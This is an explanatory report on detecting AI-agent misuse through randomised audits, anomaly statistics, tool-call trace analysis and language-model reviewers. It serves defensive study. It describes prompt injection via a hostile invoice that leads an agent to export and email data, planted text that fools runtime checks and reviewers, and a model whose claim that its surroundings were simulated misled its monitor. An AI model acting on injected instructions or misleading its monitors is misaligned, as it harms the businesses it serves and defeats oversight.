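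After sessions end, software should randomly choose which ones to audit, so that neither an agent nor an intruder can know during a session whether anybody will read its log.

### Setting the odds

A misuser who knows how an auditor chooses what to check can pick the safest option. Audit games, which apply inspection games to this problem, are used to calculate the checking odds that leave the misuser with the least to gain. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) was written with hospitals in mind, where an employee may look at patient records without good reason. In its model, the auditor can check only one of several targets, and announces the punishment and the odds of checking each target. The misuser then chooses the most attractive one.

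In a simplified example, exporting the supplier table is worth 100 to a misuser, and searching the manager's mailbox is worth 25. The auditor has time to check only one of them, and a misuser who gets caught gains nothing but isn't punished. If the auditor always checks exports, the misuser searches the mailbox and gains 25. If the auditor checks each half the time, the misuser exports the table and gains 50 on average. The auditor does best by checking exports 80% of the time and the mailbox 20%, because the misuser then gains only 20 on average either way.

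The odds can be public, as long as each individual draw stays secret. Blocki and colleagues consider this an advantage because an audit should not depend on people not knowing how it works. They proved that an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the best odds and punishment, but they did not test it on audit data. Punishment also does little to deter an anonymous thief or the agent itself, so that part of the model applies mainly to employees. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, each of whom may be able to check only certain targets. For example, a mail administrator may not have access to the database log.

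Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, used about six weeks of real logs from the medical records system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Staff there open records about 1.8 million times on a working day and set off more than 30,000 alerts, too many to investigate. Their method chooses at random which type of alert to investigate first and limits the effort spent on each type.

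Suppose there are 100 export alerts and 40 mailbox alerts, and the auditor has time to investigate 60. If exports always come first, the auditor never gets to the mailbox alerts. If the auditor instead investigates at most 40 of each type and tosses a coin to decide which type comes first, they investigate an average of 30% of export alerts and 75% of mailbox alerts, so a misuser can't count on either type being ignored.

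Yan and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so their software looks for a good approximation. On the hospital logs and on 1,000 credit applications, it significantly outperformed methods that ignore how attackers respond. They assume that attackers know the policy and respond rationally, and that the logs are tamper-proof. Misuse that sets off no alert never enters the queue, so a company using this method would still need to audit a random sample of ordinary sessions.

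Newer theory hasn't removed these limits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies but leaves open cases where the number of agents is finite or the checks are noisy or incomplete. Both apply to an auditor who checks ten agents and sometimes misses misuse.

None of the studies described here tested an audit schedule on AI agents. The people inspected were fish vendors and hospital staff, and most of the other results are mathematical. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites Blocki and colleagues, so audit games have at least reached the AI literature. The lack of tests on agents matters most for results that assume the misuser weighs the risk of getting caught. A thief with a stolen key may do that, but an agent following an instruction hidden in an invoice probably isn't affected by the audit dates. For such an agent, the company can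 rely on the simpler lag calculations, which assume nothing about the agent's knowledge or goals.

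## Which changes in volume and pattern reveal misuse?

An auditor has to pick out the few calls worth reading from the thousand or so that the invoice agent makes each night. Software can help by checking every call against fixed rules or by comparing each night's activity with a baseline.

### Rules that need no learning

A company can write rules for some simple signs of misuse before it knows how the agent usually behaves. To apply them, the software needs only the task schedule and a running list of the addresses, resources and permissions each credential has used.

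| Flag a credential when it | Misuse this would catch | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in from a new address | An outsider uses the agent's key | The company moved the agent to another server |
| Is in use after its task ended | A colleague uses last winter's key in May | A job restarted after a crash |
| Reaches a resource it has never touched | The agent searches the manager's mailbox | A new supplier has a new folder |
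| Uses a permission for the first time | The agent exports the supplier table | The tax adviser needs the first quarterly file |

A first-use check flags each permission only once, so after the agent has exported the tax adviser's file, a hostile invoice could trigger another export without a flag. The company could instead flag any use of a permission that had gone unused for 60 days, which would cause about four false flags a year.

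New resources can cause far more false flags than that. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, studied the Amazon cloud logs of five organisations and found that routine creation of new resources could set off bursts of false flags. They added a second check for whether the account usually performs that type of action, regardless of the resource. With such a check, the invoice agent could open a new supplier's folder without being flagged, but would still be flagged for opening a mailbox.

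Adding up points for several weak signs can also reduce false flags. In one set of rules that Nandan and colleagues used for comparison, an unfamiliar resource might score 0.15, an unfamiliar type of event 0.1, and a burst of more than 50 events in five minutes 0.2. The software flags an event when its total reaches 0.5. The search of the manager's mailbox would score about 0.25, so the software would not flag it. A company that uses points should therefore keep a separate rule for its most sensitive resources.

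### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is planted and has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The invoice company could leave one, labelled as a key to the payroll database, in a configuration file. The key opens nothing, but the login service flags every attempt to use it.

False alarms are rare, though a security scan that tests every key it finds would cause one. The agent itself might also try the key after failing to log in with its own. The company would want to know that its agent tries keys it wasn't given, even if nobody told it to.

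Decoys work only against someone who goes looking for more access. The hostile invoice and the mailbox search both relied on permissions the agent already had, so a decoy would have revealed neither. Copying a decoy also doesn't trigger an alert. The coding assistant that sent a whole configuration file to an outside service would have sent any decoy in it too, and the company would have learned of the leak only if somebody later tried the decoy key.

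An intruder may also pick a real key first. If a folder holds four working keys and one decoy, someone who tries a single key at random has a 20% chance of choosing the decoy. An unused decoy is therefore weak evidence that nobody has been in the folder.

### Baselines for agents, credentials and groups

Other kinds of misuse show only as a change from normal activity, so the company has to decide whose activity to measure. A baseline for one agent might cover how many records it reads, which tools it uses and when it runs. Separate baselines for each agent are usually better than one for the whole company, because 2,000 reads a day may be ordinary for a reporting agent and alarming for the invoice agent. Nandan and colleagues also judge events by account and resource, which they believe helped reduce false alerts.

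A baseline for a credential also counts calls from outside the agent's software, so an outsider's use of the invoice agent's key would appear as a rise above it. The rise is harder to detect when agents share a key, because ten extra reads are a 10% increase for one agent that makes 100 a day but only 1% for ten such agents combined.

The company can also compare similar agents, such as the invoice agents of five branches. If all five read more data at the end of the month, the likely cause is a heavier workload, but a rise at only one branch is worth investigating. This comparison can reveal misuse that began before the company had a baseline for an agent, provided that most of the agents in the group are not being misused. It would not help if a supplier sent the same hostile invoice to every branch.

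### New agents and changed agents

A new agent has no history to compare with. *MI9* (2025), which proposes a way to govern agents while they run, suggests borrowing a baseline from agents with similar goals. If there are none, the company can start with cautious thresholds and refine them as data accumulates, while the fixed rules continue to work.

A new model, prompt or tool can suddenly change an agent's behavior without any misuse. To judge the size of the change, the company first needs to know how much the agent's behavior varies when its setup stays the same. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running an agent repeatedly on the same task with the same model version, configuration, tools and initial memory. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a shift after a model change as drift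 only if it exceeds the differences between runs of the old setup.

Suppose the company runs the old invoice agent ten times on the same 50 invoices, in a test copy of its systems, and the agent makes 160 to 185 calls per run. If the new version makes 175, the company can probably keep the old baseline for call volume. If it makes 240, somebody should find out what the extra calls do before accepting them as normal. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* warns that one measurement is not enough. The new version might make the same number of calls but to different tools.

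Logs also change continuously because of software updates and configuration changes, according to *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models. If an update renames the export tool, the software checking the logs may treat every export as a new kind of action.

### Catching a small daily theft

Suppose the invoice agent reads an average of 100 supplier records a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the daily counts are independent and normally distributed. If somebody then uses the agent's access to read 10 extra records a day from the usual address, no fixed rule is likely to catch it.

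The simplest alarm goes off when a day's count exceeds 130, three standard deviations above the normal average of 100. The misuse raises the average to 110, so each day has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 130. The alarm takes about 44 days on average to go off, by which time the misuser has read about 440 records.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day. If $x_n$ is the count on day *n*, the update rule is

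$$S_n = \max(0,\ S_{n-1} + x_n - 100 - 5)$$

The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold of 50. The 5, called the allowance, lowers the sum by an average of 5 on a normal day, though the sum never falls below zero. In this example, the misuse starts on day 4. The sum then rises by an average of 5 a day, so it takes about ten days to pass 50.

| Day | Reads | Reads minus 105 | Sum |
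|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 101 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 112 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 104 | −1 | 6 |
| 6 | 121 | 16 | 22 |
| 7 | 109 | 4 | 26 |
| 8 | 98 | −7 | 19 |
| 9 | 117 | 12 | 31 |
| 10 | 113 | 8 | 39 |
| 11 | 106 | 1 | 40 |
| 12 | 108 | 3 | 43 |
| 13 | 119 | 14 | 57 |

The alarm goes off on day 13, the tenth day of misuse, although no single day came close to 130. The auditor can also use the table to estimate when the misuse began and how much it raised the daily average. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, estimates the start of a shift as the day after the sum was last zero, which correctly gives day 4 here. Dividing the final sum by the ten days from day 4 to day 13 gives 5.7, and adding this to 105 gives an estimated new average of 110.7 reads a day.

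Faster detection doesn't cause more false alarms in this case. The table below gives the average number of days before each alarm goes off. The CUSUM's false-alarm figure comes from a formula in Bourazas's lecture, and its other figures come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter.

| Extra reads per day | Alarm at 130 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 | 938 |
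| 5 | 161 | 38 |
| 10 | 44 | 10 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Bourazas explains that an allowance of half the expected excess detects an excess of that size soonest, on average, for a given false-alarm rate. The simple alarm is slightly faster for a sudden jump of 30 reads, so people often run both, according to the chapter. Together, they would cause a false alarm every 414 days at worst. That is tolerable for one agent, but a company with 100 similar agents would have one about every four days.

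If the company has just replaced a key after suspected misuse, it can make the CUSUM more sensitive by starting the sum at 25 instead of zero. According to the chapter, this head start cuts the average time to detect 10 extra reads from 10.4 days to 6.4. In a version that detects both rises and falls, the average time between false alarms drops only from 465 days to 430.

These figures hold only if the counts are independent from day to day. But one busy day for invoices often follows another, so the sum can climb without any misuse. Bourazas gives an example in which moderate dependence of this kind shortens the time between false alarms from 200 days to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day's count from earlier days and apply the CUSUM to the difference between the prediction and the actual count.

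### How an isolation forest finds odd sessions

A CUSUM tracks one measure at a time, while an isolation forest (a method from 2008) can look for sessions that are unusual across several measures, without needing labelled examples of misuse.

The software first turns each session into a row of numbers, called features, such as counts of records read, tables exported and emails sent to new addresses. It picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest, then splits the sessions into those above the value and those below. It keeps splitting each group the same way, forming a tree, until every session is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. The software builds many trees from random samples of sessions and averages the number of splits needed to isolate each session.

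Unusual sessions separate early because they have few neighbours. Suppose five sessions read 96, 99, 101, 104 and 200 records. The first split falls at a random point between 96 and 200, so it has a 92% chance of landing between 104 and 200 and immediately isolating the session that read 200 records. The session that read 101 has neighbours on both sides, so isolating it takes at least two splits.

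The standard score for a session is

$$s = 2^{-\bar{h}/c}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is its average number of splits and *c* is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 sessions. A session that takes 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. The company chooses the score above which it flags a session.

A high isolation forest score means only that a session is rare. The quarterly export for the tax adviser would score high, but a day with 110 reads would go unnoticed because it resembles many normal days. The CUSUM is therefore still needed to detect a slow theft.

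### Recent tests on security logs

The tests described here used logs of people and ordinary software, and several used invented data. Their results depend heavily on how the researchers built each test.

Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026) got the best scores, in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*. They tested an isolation forest on 8,500 synthetic cloud records with eight features, including source address reputation and call rate. It flagged 91.2% of the actual misuse (recall), and 94.4% of the records it flagged were misuse (precision).

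Those conditions favored the method. Attacks made up 15% of the records, and the researchers configured the forest for exactly that share. If only one record in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9%. The test was also partly circular, because the researchers assigned the labels from ranges of a risk score based on the same eight features. Pandey and colleagues caution that the results do not show how the method would perform on real logs.

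In *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), an isolation forest did much worse on synthetic audit logs of health records. It found about 23% of the 99 anomalous sessions in a set of roughly 500. The paper reports a precision of about 77%, but its stated false-alarm rate of 7% would imply about 45%. On a second, more complex set, fixed rules found about 48% of the anomalies, with a noticeable number of false alarms.

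Many studies of insider misuse rely on the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes it as synthetic activity logs of 1,000 employees over 17 months in 2010 and 2011. In one version, 70 of them misuse their access. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that the data predates language models and lacks records that modern offices produce, such as chat threads and work tickets. The dataset therefore only loosely resembles the logs of an AI agent.

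*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), which mistakenly calls this dataset real, tested several methods for identifying the guilty employees. An isolation forest scored 0.609 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. It appears to have raised about 15 false alarms a day, compared with about 80 for a set of rules and thresholds that scored 0.491. A stricter method raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but found almost none of the guilty employees and scored 0.031. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) criticises earlier work on CERT for reporting measures that hide the burden of false alarms.

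*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compared rules, statistics and language models on the same login activity in a small laboratory test of 75 scenarios, 51 of them anomalous. It used Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system, for the rules. Its statistical method was a random cut forest, a relative of the isolation forest designed for streaming data.

| Method | Anomalies found, of 51 | False alarms, of 24 normal scenarios |
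|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 16 | 1 |
| Random cut forest | 13 | 0 |
| Best language model | 45 | 2 |

The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, was already old and small. But it had the advantage of receiving a written summary of each scenario instead of raw logs, along with a list of suspicious signs to consider. One summary described several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. A person or program has to connect these events before the model can assess them. Another model gave a usable answer in only 22 of the 75 scenarios.

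The most realistic test is by Nandan and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company CrowdStrike. They collected 60 days of real cloud logs from each of five organisations, trained a model on the first 57 days and tested it on the last three. The model treats accounts and resources as nodes in a network and each event as a link between them, then scores how usual each link is. One security expert graded every alert from the model and from the points-based rules. These are the totals for all five organisations.

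| Expert's grade | Alerts from the network model | Alerts from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 942 | 3,282 |
| Low risk | 114 | 75 |
| Medium risk or higher | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 1,066 | 3,358 |

The model raised about a third as many alerts and found more that mattered, but 88% of its alerts were still harmless. Seven of its ten more serious findings came from one organisation. Some of these seem to have been staff using unusual software to connect cloud storage as a network drive, which is risky but not necessarily misuse. A typical security team would still welcome the lower volume. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes analysts struggling to tell real threats from false ones because they receive so many alerts.

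The expert looked only at events that one of the two methods had flagged, so nobody knows how much misuse both missed. The model may have raised fewer alerts partly because it missed more misuse. Nandan and colleagues recommend regularly checking a random sample of events that no method flagged.

### How a baseline goes wrong

Misuse that is already under way when the software measures normal activity becomes part of the baseline. If the theft of 10 records a day began before the company measured the invoice agent's activity, the baseline average would be 110, and the CUSUM would not raise an alarm while the theft continued. A second CUSUM that detects decreases could raise an alarm once the theft stopped and the count dropped to 100.

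The method in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* assumes that its training data contains no anomalies. A company looking for silent misuse can't guarantee this. Nandan and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training their model to treat known warning signs, such as refused requests, as unusual however often they appeared, but this helps only with misuse that leaves such signs.

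Misuse can also enter a baseline later if the software keeps updating it. If the baseline is the average of the latest 30 days, 15 days of the theft would raise it from 100 to 105, and after 30 days the theft would no longer show as an excess. Similarly, in Nandan and colleagues' test, their model missed someone deleting a storage folder by hand because the same account had recently taken several other actions on that folder, which made the deletion look like a repeat.

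*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) compared updated and frozen baselines on a simulated agent that gradually moved from safe tools to riskier ones it was also allowed to use. The score against an updated baseline peaked at 0.388 and fell to 0.270 by the end of the 300-step run, although the agent had not returned to its earlier behavior. The score against a frozen baseline kept rising but did not reach its alarm level until about 200 steps after the change began. The simulations were small and the two scores use different scales, but the results support keeping a frozen baseline and replacing it only after someone has audited the period the new one covers.

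Even an accurate baseline can be of little use if normal activity varies a lot. If the standard deviation of the agent's daily reads were 100 instead of 10, a CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would take about 235 days to detect 10 extra reads a day, by Bourazas's formula. High variation can also hide much larger changes, as METR found when a thief's heavy use of its key passed for ordinary evaluations. The company can often remove much of this variation by accounting for workload. If most of it comes from the number of invoices, the software can compare each day's reads with the number expected for that many invoices. If that brought the standard deviation back to 10, detection would again take about ten days.

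## Can the sequence of tool calls show that an agent left its task?

Counting an agent's calls leaves out their order and the data that passed between them. The table shows the invoice agent's calls on two nights, with each night shortened to a single invoice.

| Step | Harmless night | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice | Read the hostile invoice |
| 2 | Look up the order | Export the supplier table |
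| 3 | Mark the invoice as matched | Email the file to an outside address |
| 4 | Email the summary to the clerk | Look up the order |
| 5 | Export the supplier table for the tax adviser | Mark the invoice as matched |
| 6 | Email the clerk that the file is ready | Email the summary to the clerk |

Both nights have one read, one look-up, one mark, one export and two emails. Neither a CUSUM on any of these counts nor an isolation forest given only the counts could distinguish the two nights. A rule that flags emails to new recipients would catch this leak, but it would miss a leak to an address the agent had used before. A rule against sending email after an export would flag both nights.

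### How likely is the next call?

A sequence model estimates how likely each call is, given the calls before it. The simplest version uses only the previous call. To build one, the company counts how often each call has followed every other call. These counts cover a year of 260 nights, with 300 invoices a night and four exports for the tax adviser.

| Previous call | Look up | Mark | Read | Export | Email | End of run |
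|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 78,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look up | 26,000 | 78,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 77,740 | 0 | 260 | 0 |
| Export | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 260 |

The leak includes an export straight after a read and a look-up straight after an email, neither of which has happened before. The software usually adds one to each count so that it doesn't treat new steps as impossible. The chance of an export after a read is then 1 in 78,006, and the chance of a look-up after an email is 1 in 270. When the probabilities of all the steps are multiplied, the harmless night comes out about 390,000 times as likely as the leak.

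On a full night, the software would multiply about 1,000 probabilities, so even an ordinary night would look extremely unlikely. It could compare the average probability per call instead, but two unlikely steps barely change an average over 1,000 calls. Flagging individual unlikely steps works better for detecting a short leak.

This model still leaves out the content of the calls. If the agent attached the supplier table to the email at step 6 and sent it to a stranger, the order of calls would be the same as on the harmless night.

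### Following data from source to destination

Graph methods can catch that case. They represent each call as a point and link it to any later call that used its result. In the leak, the export returned file-5583, and the email had that file attached and took its recipient from the invoice. An auditor can therefore trace the supplier table to an outside address, and that address back to the hostile text. On the harmless night, the only email that mentioned the file went to the clerk.

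Unless the logs record these links, the software has to guess them. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, links two calls if the later call's arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier result, or any of its first five words that has more than four characters. This method would probably link the export to the email through the file's name, but miss an address near the bottom of the invoice. It could also miss data the agent had reworded. *AgentTrails* (2026) rebuilds similar graphs from chronological logs, but describes itself as preliminary and notes that no benchmark exists for checking the links' quality.

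Zavrak tested how much different kinds of information help detect attacks, using 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Detectors were compared by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A graph model scored 0.64 with tool names, result lengths and the links between calls, but no readable content. It scored 0.917 with the text of the arguments and results. A simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975 using the same text without any links.

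The attacks mostly changed what the calls contained, not which tools the agent used, so the order of the calls revealed little. A company that logs only tool names and times would miss many attacks of this kind, though order may still help detect other kinds.

### TraceAegis: learning a workflow from past traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines a check on the order of tool calls with a check on their content. The software needs only each call's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which a tool gateway can record. It doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning, which a company may be unable to get for an agent it bought.

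Their main example is a clinic's agent that directs patients to the right department. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, asks which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then gets a checklist from each department.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels, using past traces that the company considers normal. A tool's starting level depends on its earliest position in any trace. If orthopaedics comes before psychiatry in one trace and after it in another, both go on the same level. Each change can affect other traces, so the software repeats the process until the levels stop changing. In the end, the keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and the departments on level 3.

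It then splits each trace into units with one tool from each level. The trace for a patient sent to both orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department. With this split, a new combination of familiar departments doesn't look like a new kind of behaviour.

Finally, a language model turns the units into rules. For example, if one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule is that knee or arm pain can lead to orthopaedics.

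To check a new trace, TraceAegis splits it the same way and flags it if any unit breaks the learned order. If the order is fine, a language model compares the content with the rules. A trace in which the agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the first check and fail the second.

The invoice company would have to divide each night's trace by invoice before using this method. Over a whole night, the agent repeats the same three steps 300 times, so each tool comes both before and after the others, and the method would put them all on one level. Once the trace is divided, the hostile invoice stands out because, unlike ordinary invoices, it leads to an export.

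Under its instructions, the content check accepts a condition if at least one item matches, even if there are extra items, so an email to both the clerk and a stranger might pass. TraceAegis also never discards a relationship it has learned, including any learned from misuse in the past traces.

### How TraceAegis performed

Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and an agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, caused by improper requests or hostile tool results. The other half had a familiar sequence but the wrong content. For example, a request for a supplier audit was sent to the equipment division, even though an audit is a service.

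They tried five language models, both inside TraceAegis and reviewing traces alone. The table shows one of the strongest and the weakest.

| Method | Clinic precision | Clinic recall | Purchasing precision | Purchasing recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 94% | 78% | 95% | 76% |
| TraceAegis with Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 93% | 77% | 71% |
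| Gemma-3-27B alone | 59% | 76% | 98% | 35% |

In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 traces with an unfamiliar sequence, whichever language model it used. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 traces with the wrong content, depending on the model. The order of tool calls was therefore very strong evidence for an agent with a fixed workflow.

The levels mattered more than the rules. With GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic data, removing the rules lowered F1 from 0.948 to 0.892, while removing the levels lowered it to 0.499. Without the levels, the language model combined several unrelated departments into one confused rule.

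Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's testers altered 140 call sequences, and TraceAegis flagged 132 (94%). In one case, the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. The result is encouraging because the agent was in real use, but it measures only recall. A company would also need to know how many normal traces TraceAegis flagged.

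### Checking calls against a plan

TraceAegis needs a history of normal traces, which a new agent doesn't have. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) starts from the task instead. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model uses the user's request and a list of available tools to write a plan of which tools the task needs, what values their arguments may have, and which steps must come first. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan. A plan for reconciling invoices would not include an export, and the hostile invoice couldn't add one because the model that writes the plan never sees the invoice.

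Shavit, who works at the security vendor Silverfort, tested this on AgentDojo, a public set of office, travel and banking tasks with hostile instructions planted in some of the data. The test replayed logs from an older agent based on GPT-4o.

| What the code checked | Attacks that still succeeded | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
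| Tools and order | 8.1% | 28.5% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provided most of the protection. Adding the order of the calls increased the share of attacks stopped by only 2 percentage points and the share of harmless tasks flagged by 12 points. Order was much weaker evidence here than in the purchasing test, probably because these agents can complete a task in several ways.

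Shavit reduced false flags by exempting tools that only look up the user's own data. With checks on tools and arguments, the exemption lowered the share of harmless tasks flagged from 32.9% to 25.4% without letting additional attacks through at the step that did the damage. The exemption works if the damage happens when the agent sends or changes something. It would be a poor choice for the invoice agent, because it could exempt the search of the purchasing manager's mailbox.

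The plan check also doesn't help against a thief who gives the agent a new task. In simulated account takeovers, it did no better than chance, because the calls matched the thief's request. A detector based on each user's past behaviour caught 24% of those calls, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. For calls caused by hostile text, the plan check caught 76% at the same false-alarm rate, while behavioural detectors caught 7% to 12%, so a company worried about both kinds of misuse needs both checks.

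### Do staged attacks predict rare real misuse?

All these scores come from misuse that researchers or testers planted, and there are several reasons to expect worse results on real logs.

A detector can score well by learning features of the test data instead of signs of an attack. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both the training and test data, the version without readable content scored 0.898 instead of 0.64, because it had learned which tools belonged to which task. Zavrak's stricter split prevents this. However, all the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so the detector may partly have learned that model's writing style. On a second dataset with shorter sessions, the best method missed 39% of attacks and flagged 21% of harmless sessions.

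Misuse is also much rarer in practice than in staged tests, so most flags would probably be false. TraceAegis's best clinic scores imply roughly 10 false flags in about 300 normal traces. At that rate, the invoice company would get about 10 false flags every night if it checked each of its 300 invoices separately. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) measured how often harmless activity matched its own detector's pattern and concluded that the detector could not be used alone.

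The attacks can also become outdated. Shavit tried 20 of them on a newer, undefended agent based on GPT-5.2, and none succeeded. The figures from the older agent therefore can't show how much the plan check would protect a current one. They are also weak evidence about agents that exceed their task on their own, since AgentDojo's attacks all rely on hostile text.

A company can at least measure false flags with little effort by running a detector on its own recent traces and checking the ones it flags, but this does not measure recall.

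### Asking a language model to review the trace

A language model can also judge whether a call made sense for the task, even if no rule anticipated that call. It needs the assigned task from the schedule, the agent's permissions and what each is for, and the trace.

The reviewer should judge whether each call was reasonable for the task, answer "within the task", "outside the task" or "cannot tell", and cite the records it relied on. A broader question, such as "Is anything suspicious here?", encourages the reviewer to flag anything unusual. Software can check that the cited records exist and contain the cited values, so that the reviewer can't support a verdict with invented evidence.

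A rubric for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Question | Evidence to cite | Answer "outside the task" if |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task need every tool the agent used? | Task schedule and call numbers | The agent exported a table when no tax file was due |
| Did the agent send data to anyone? | Recipient and file identifier in the mail log | A file went to anyone but the clerk |
| Did the agent read only what it needed? | Database and mail logs | The agent opened someone's mailbox |
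| Did the evidence support the agent's decision? | Invoice, order and final status | The agent marked an invoice as matched without an order |

If a recipient or file name looks wrong, the reviewer should also cite the earlier call that it came from. For the hostile invoice, a useful verdict would be: "The agent acted outside the task. It exported 2,140 supplier rows in call 614 and emailed them in call 615 to an address found only in the invoice." An auditor can check this verdict in a minute or two.

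The rubric should separate misuse from poor work. *TrajAD* (2026) uses a trained model to find the step where an agent's run went wrong, but it counts endless loops and redundant actions as anomalies. An invoice agent that looks up the same order 40 times needs fixing, but it hasn't necessarily left its task.

### OpenAI's automatic review

OpenAI uses a similar reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would take the coding agent outside its restricted workspace. The reviewer sees a shortened transcript, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval, and it gives a reason for each decision.

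Auto-review normally checks actions before they happen, but OpenAI also tried it on recorded runs from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI is describing its own product, and it doesn't give the number of runs or a false-alarm rate. A reviewer that flagged nearly every action could produce the same result, so the claim is weak evidence that auto-review would work well in a routine audit.

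### Accuracy, cost and disagreement with people

Accuracy varied widely in tests by Liu and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 alone found 78% of the abnormal clinic traces, with few false flags. Of the 150 purchasing traces that had a familiar order but the wrong content, GPT-OSS-120B found only 13 alone and 130 with TraceAegis's levels and rules.

Shavit used a language model as a second stage to review only the calls that broke the plan. The model cleared 23 of the 73 harmless calls that the code had flagged, and wrongly cleared one of 238 malicious ones. That error was debatable, because the call was an email search that also fitted the user's task.

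Reviews took a median of 3.6 seconds and used roughly 1,600 words of input each. At that speed, reviewing all 1,000 of the invoice agent's nightly calls one at a time would take an hour, while reviewing 20 flagged calls would take just over a minute.

There is less evidence on how often these reviewers disagree with people. Anthropic used a language model to grade how far agents distorted the evidence to justify their actions, and says the grades seemed well calibrated when people read individual transcripts. It doesn't give a rate of disagreement, and the grades measured biased reasoning, which isn't quite the same as misuse.

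A company can measure how often a person and the language model disagree by having them review the same 100 sessions separately. The overall rate of agreement can be misleading when misuse is rare. If each flags four sessions, with two in common, they agree on 96% of sessions but on only two of the six that either flagged. The other four are worth discussing, because the person may have made the mistake.

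### Reviewers misled by what they read

The trace contains whatever the agent read, including hostile text. Text in an invoice that led the agent to export a table might also convince the reviewer that someone had approved the export. Planted text can also fool simpler checks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that checks whether the details of a transfer came from an acceptable source. A single planted line defeated the check for nearly all the transfers it would otherwise have flagged.

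Its remedy is to trust a value only if it was returned by a look-up the agent actually made. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the system that returns the value. Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking tool results for unexpected fields, and for commands where there should only be data.

Shavit's reviewer avoids much of the problem because it isn't given tool results, but without them it can't trace where a recipient's address came from. For the invoice agent, ordinary software could trace the address and report to the reviewer only that it came from an invoice. Hostile text can still reach the reviewer through a call's arguments, and Shavit did not test attacks designed to fool it.

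The agent's own explanations can mislead a reviewer too. Anthropic tested its monitoring on recorded runs in which its models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. A language model reviewing the run accepted this and flagged about 1% of the agent's actions. When Anthropic removed the agent's written reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the reviewer flagged about 50%.

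The agent's reasoning sometimes helps the reviewer. In another run, the reviewer would probably have missed the incident if the agent hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. The safest approach may be to run two separate reviews, one with the agent's reasoning and one without, and bring in a person if either produces a flag. Using different language models for the two reviews could also help, but the same hostile text can fool both, so a second approval is weaker evidence than it seems.

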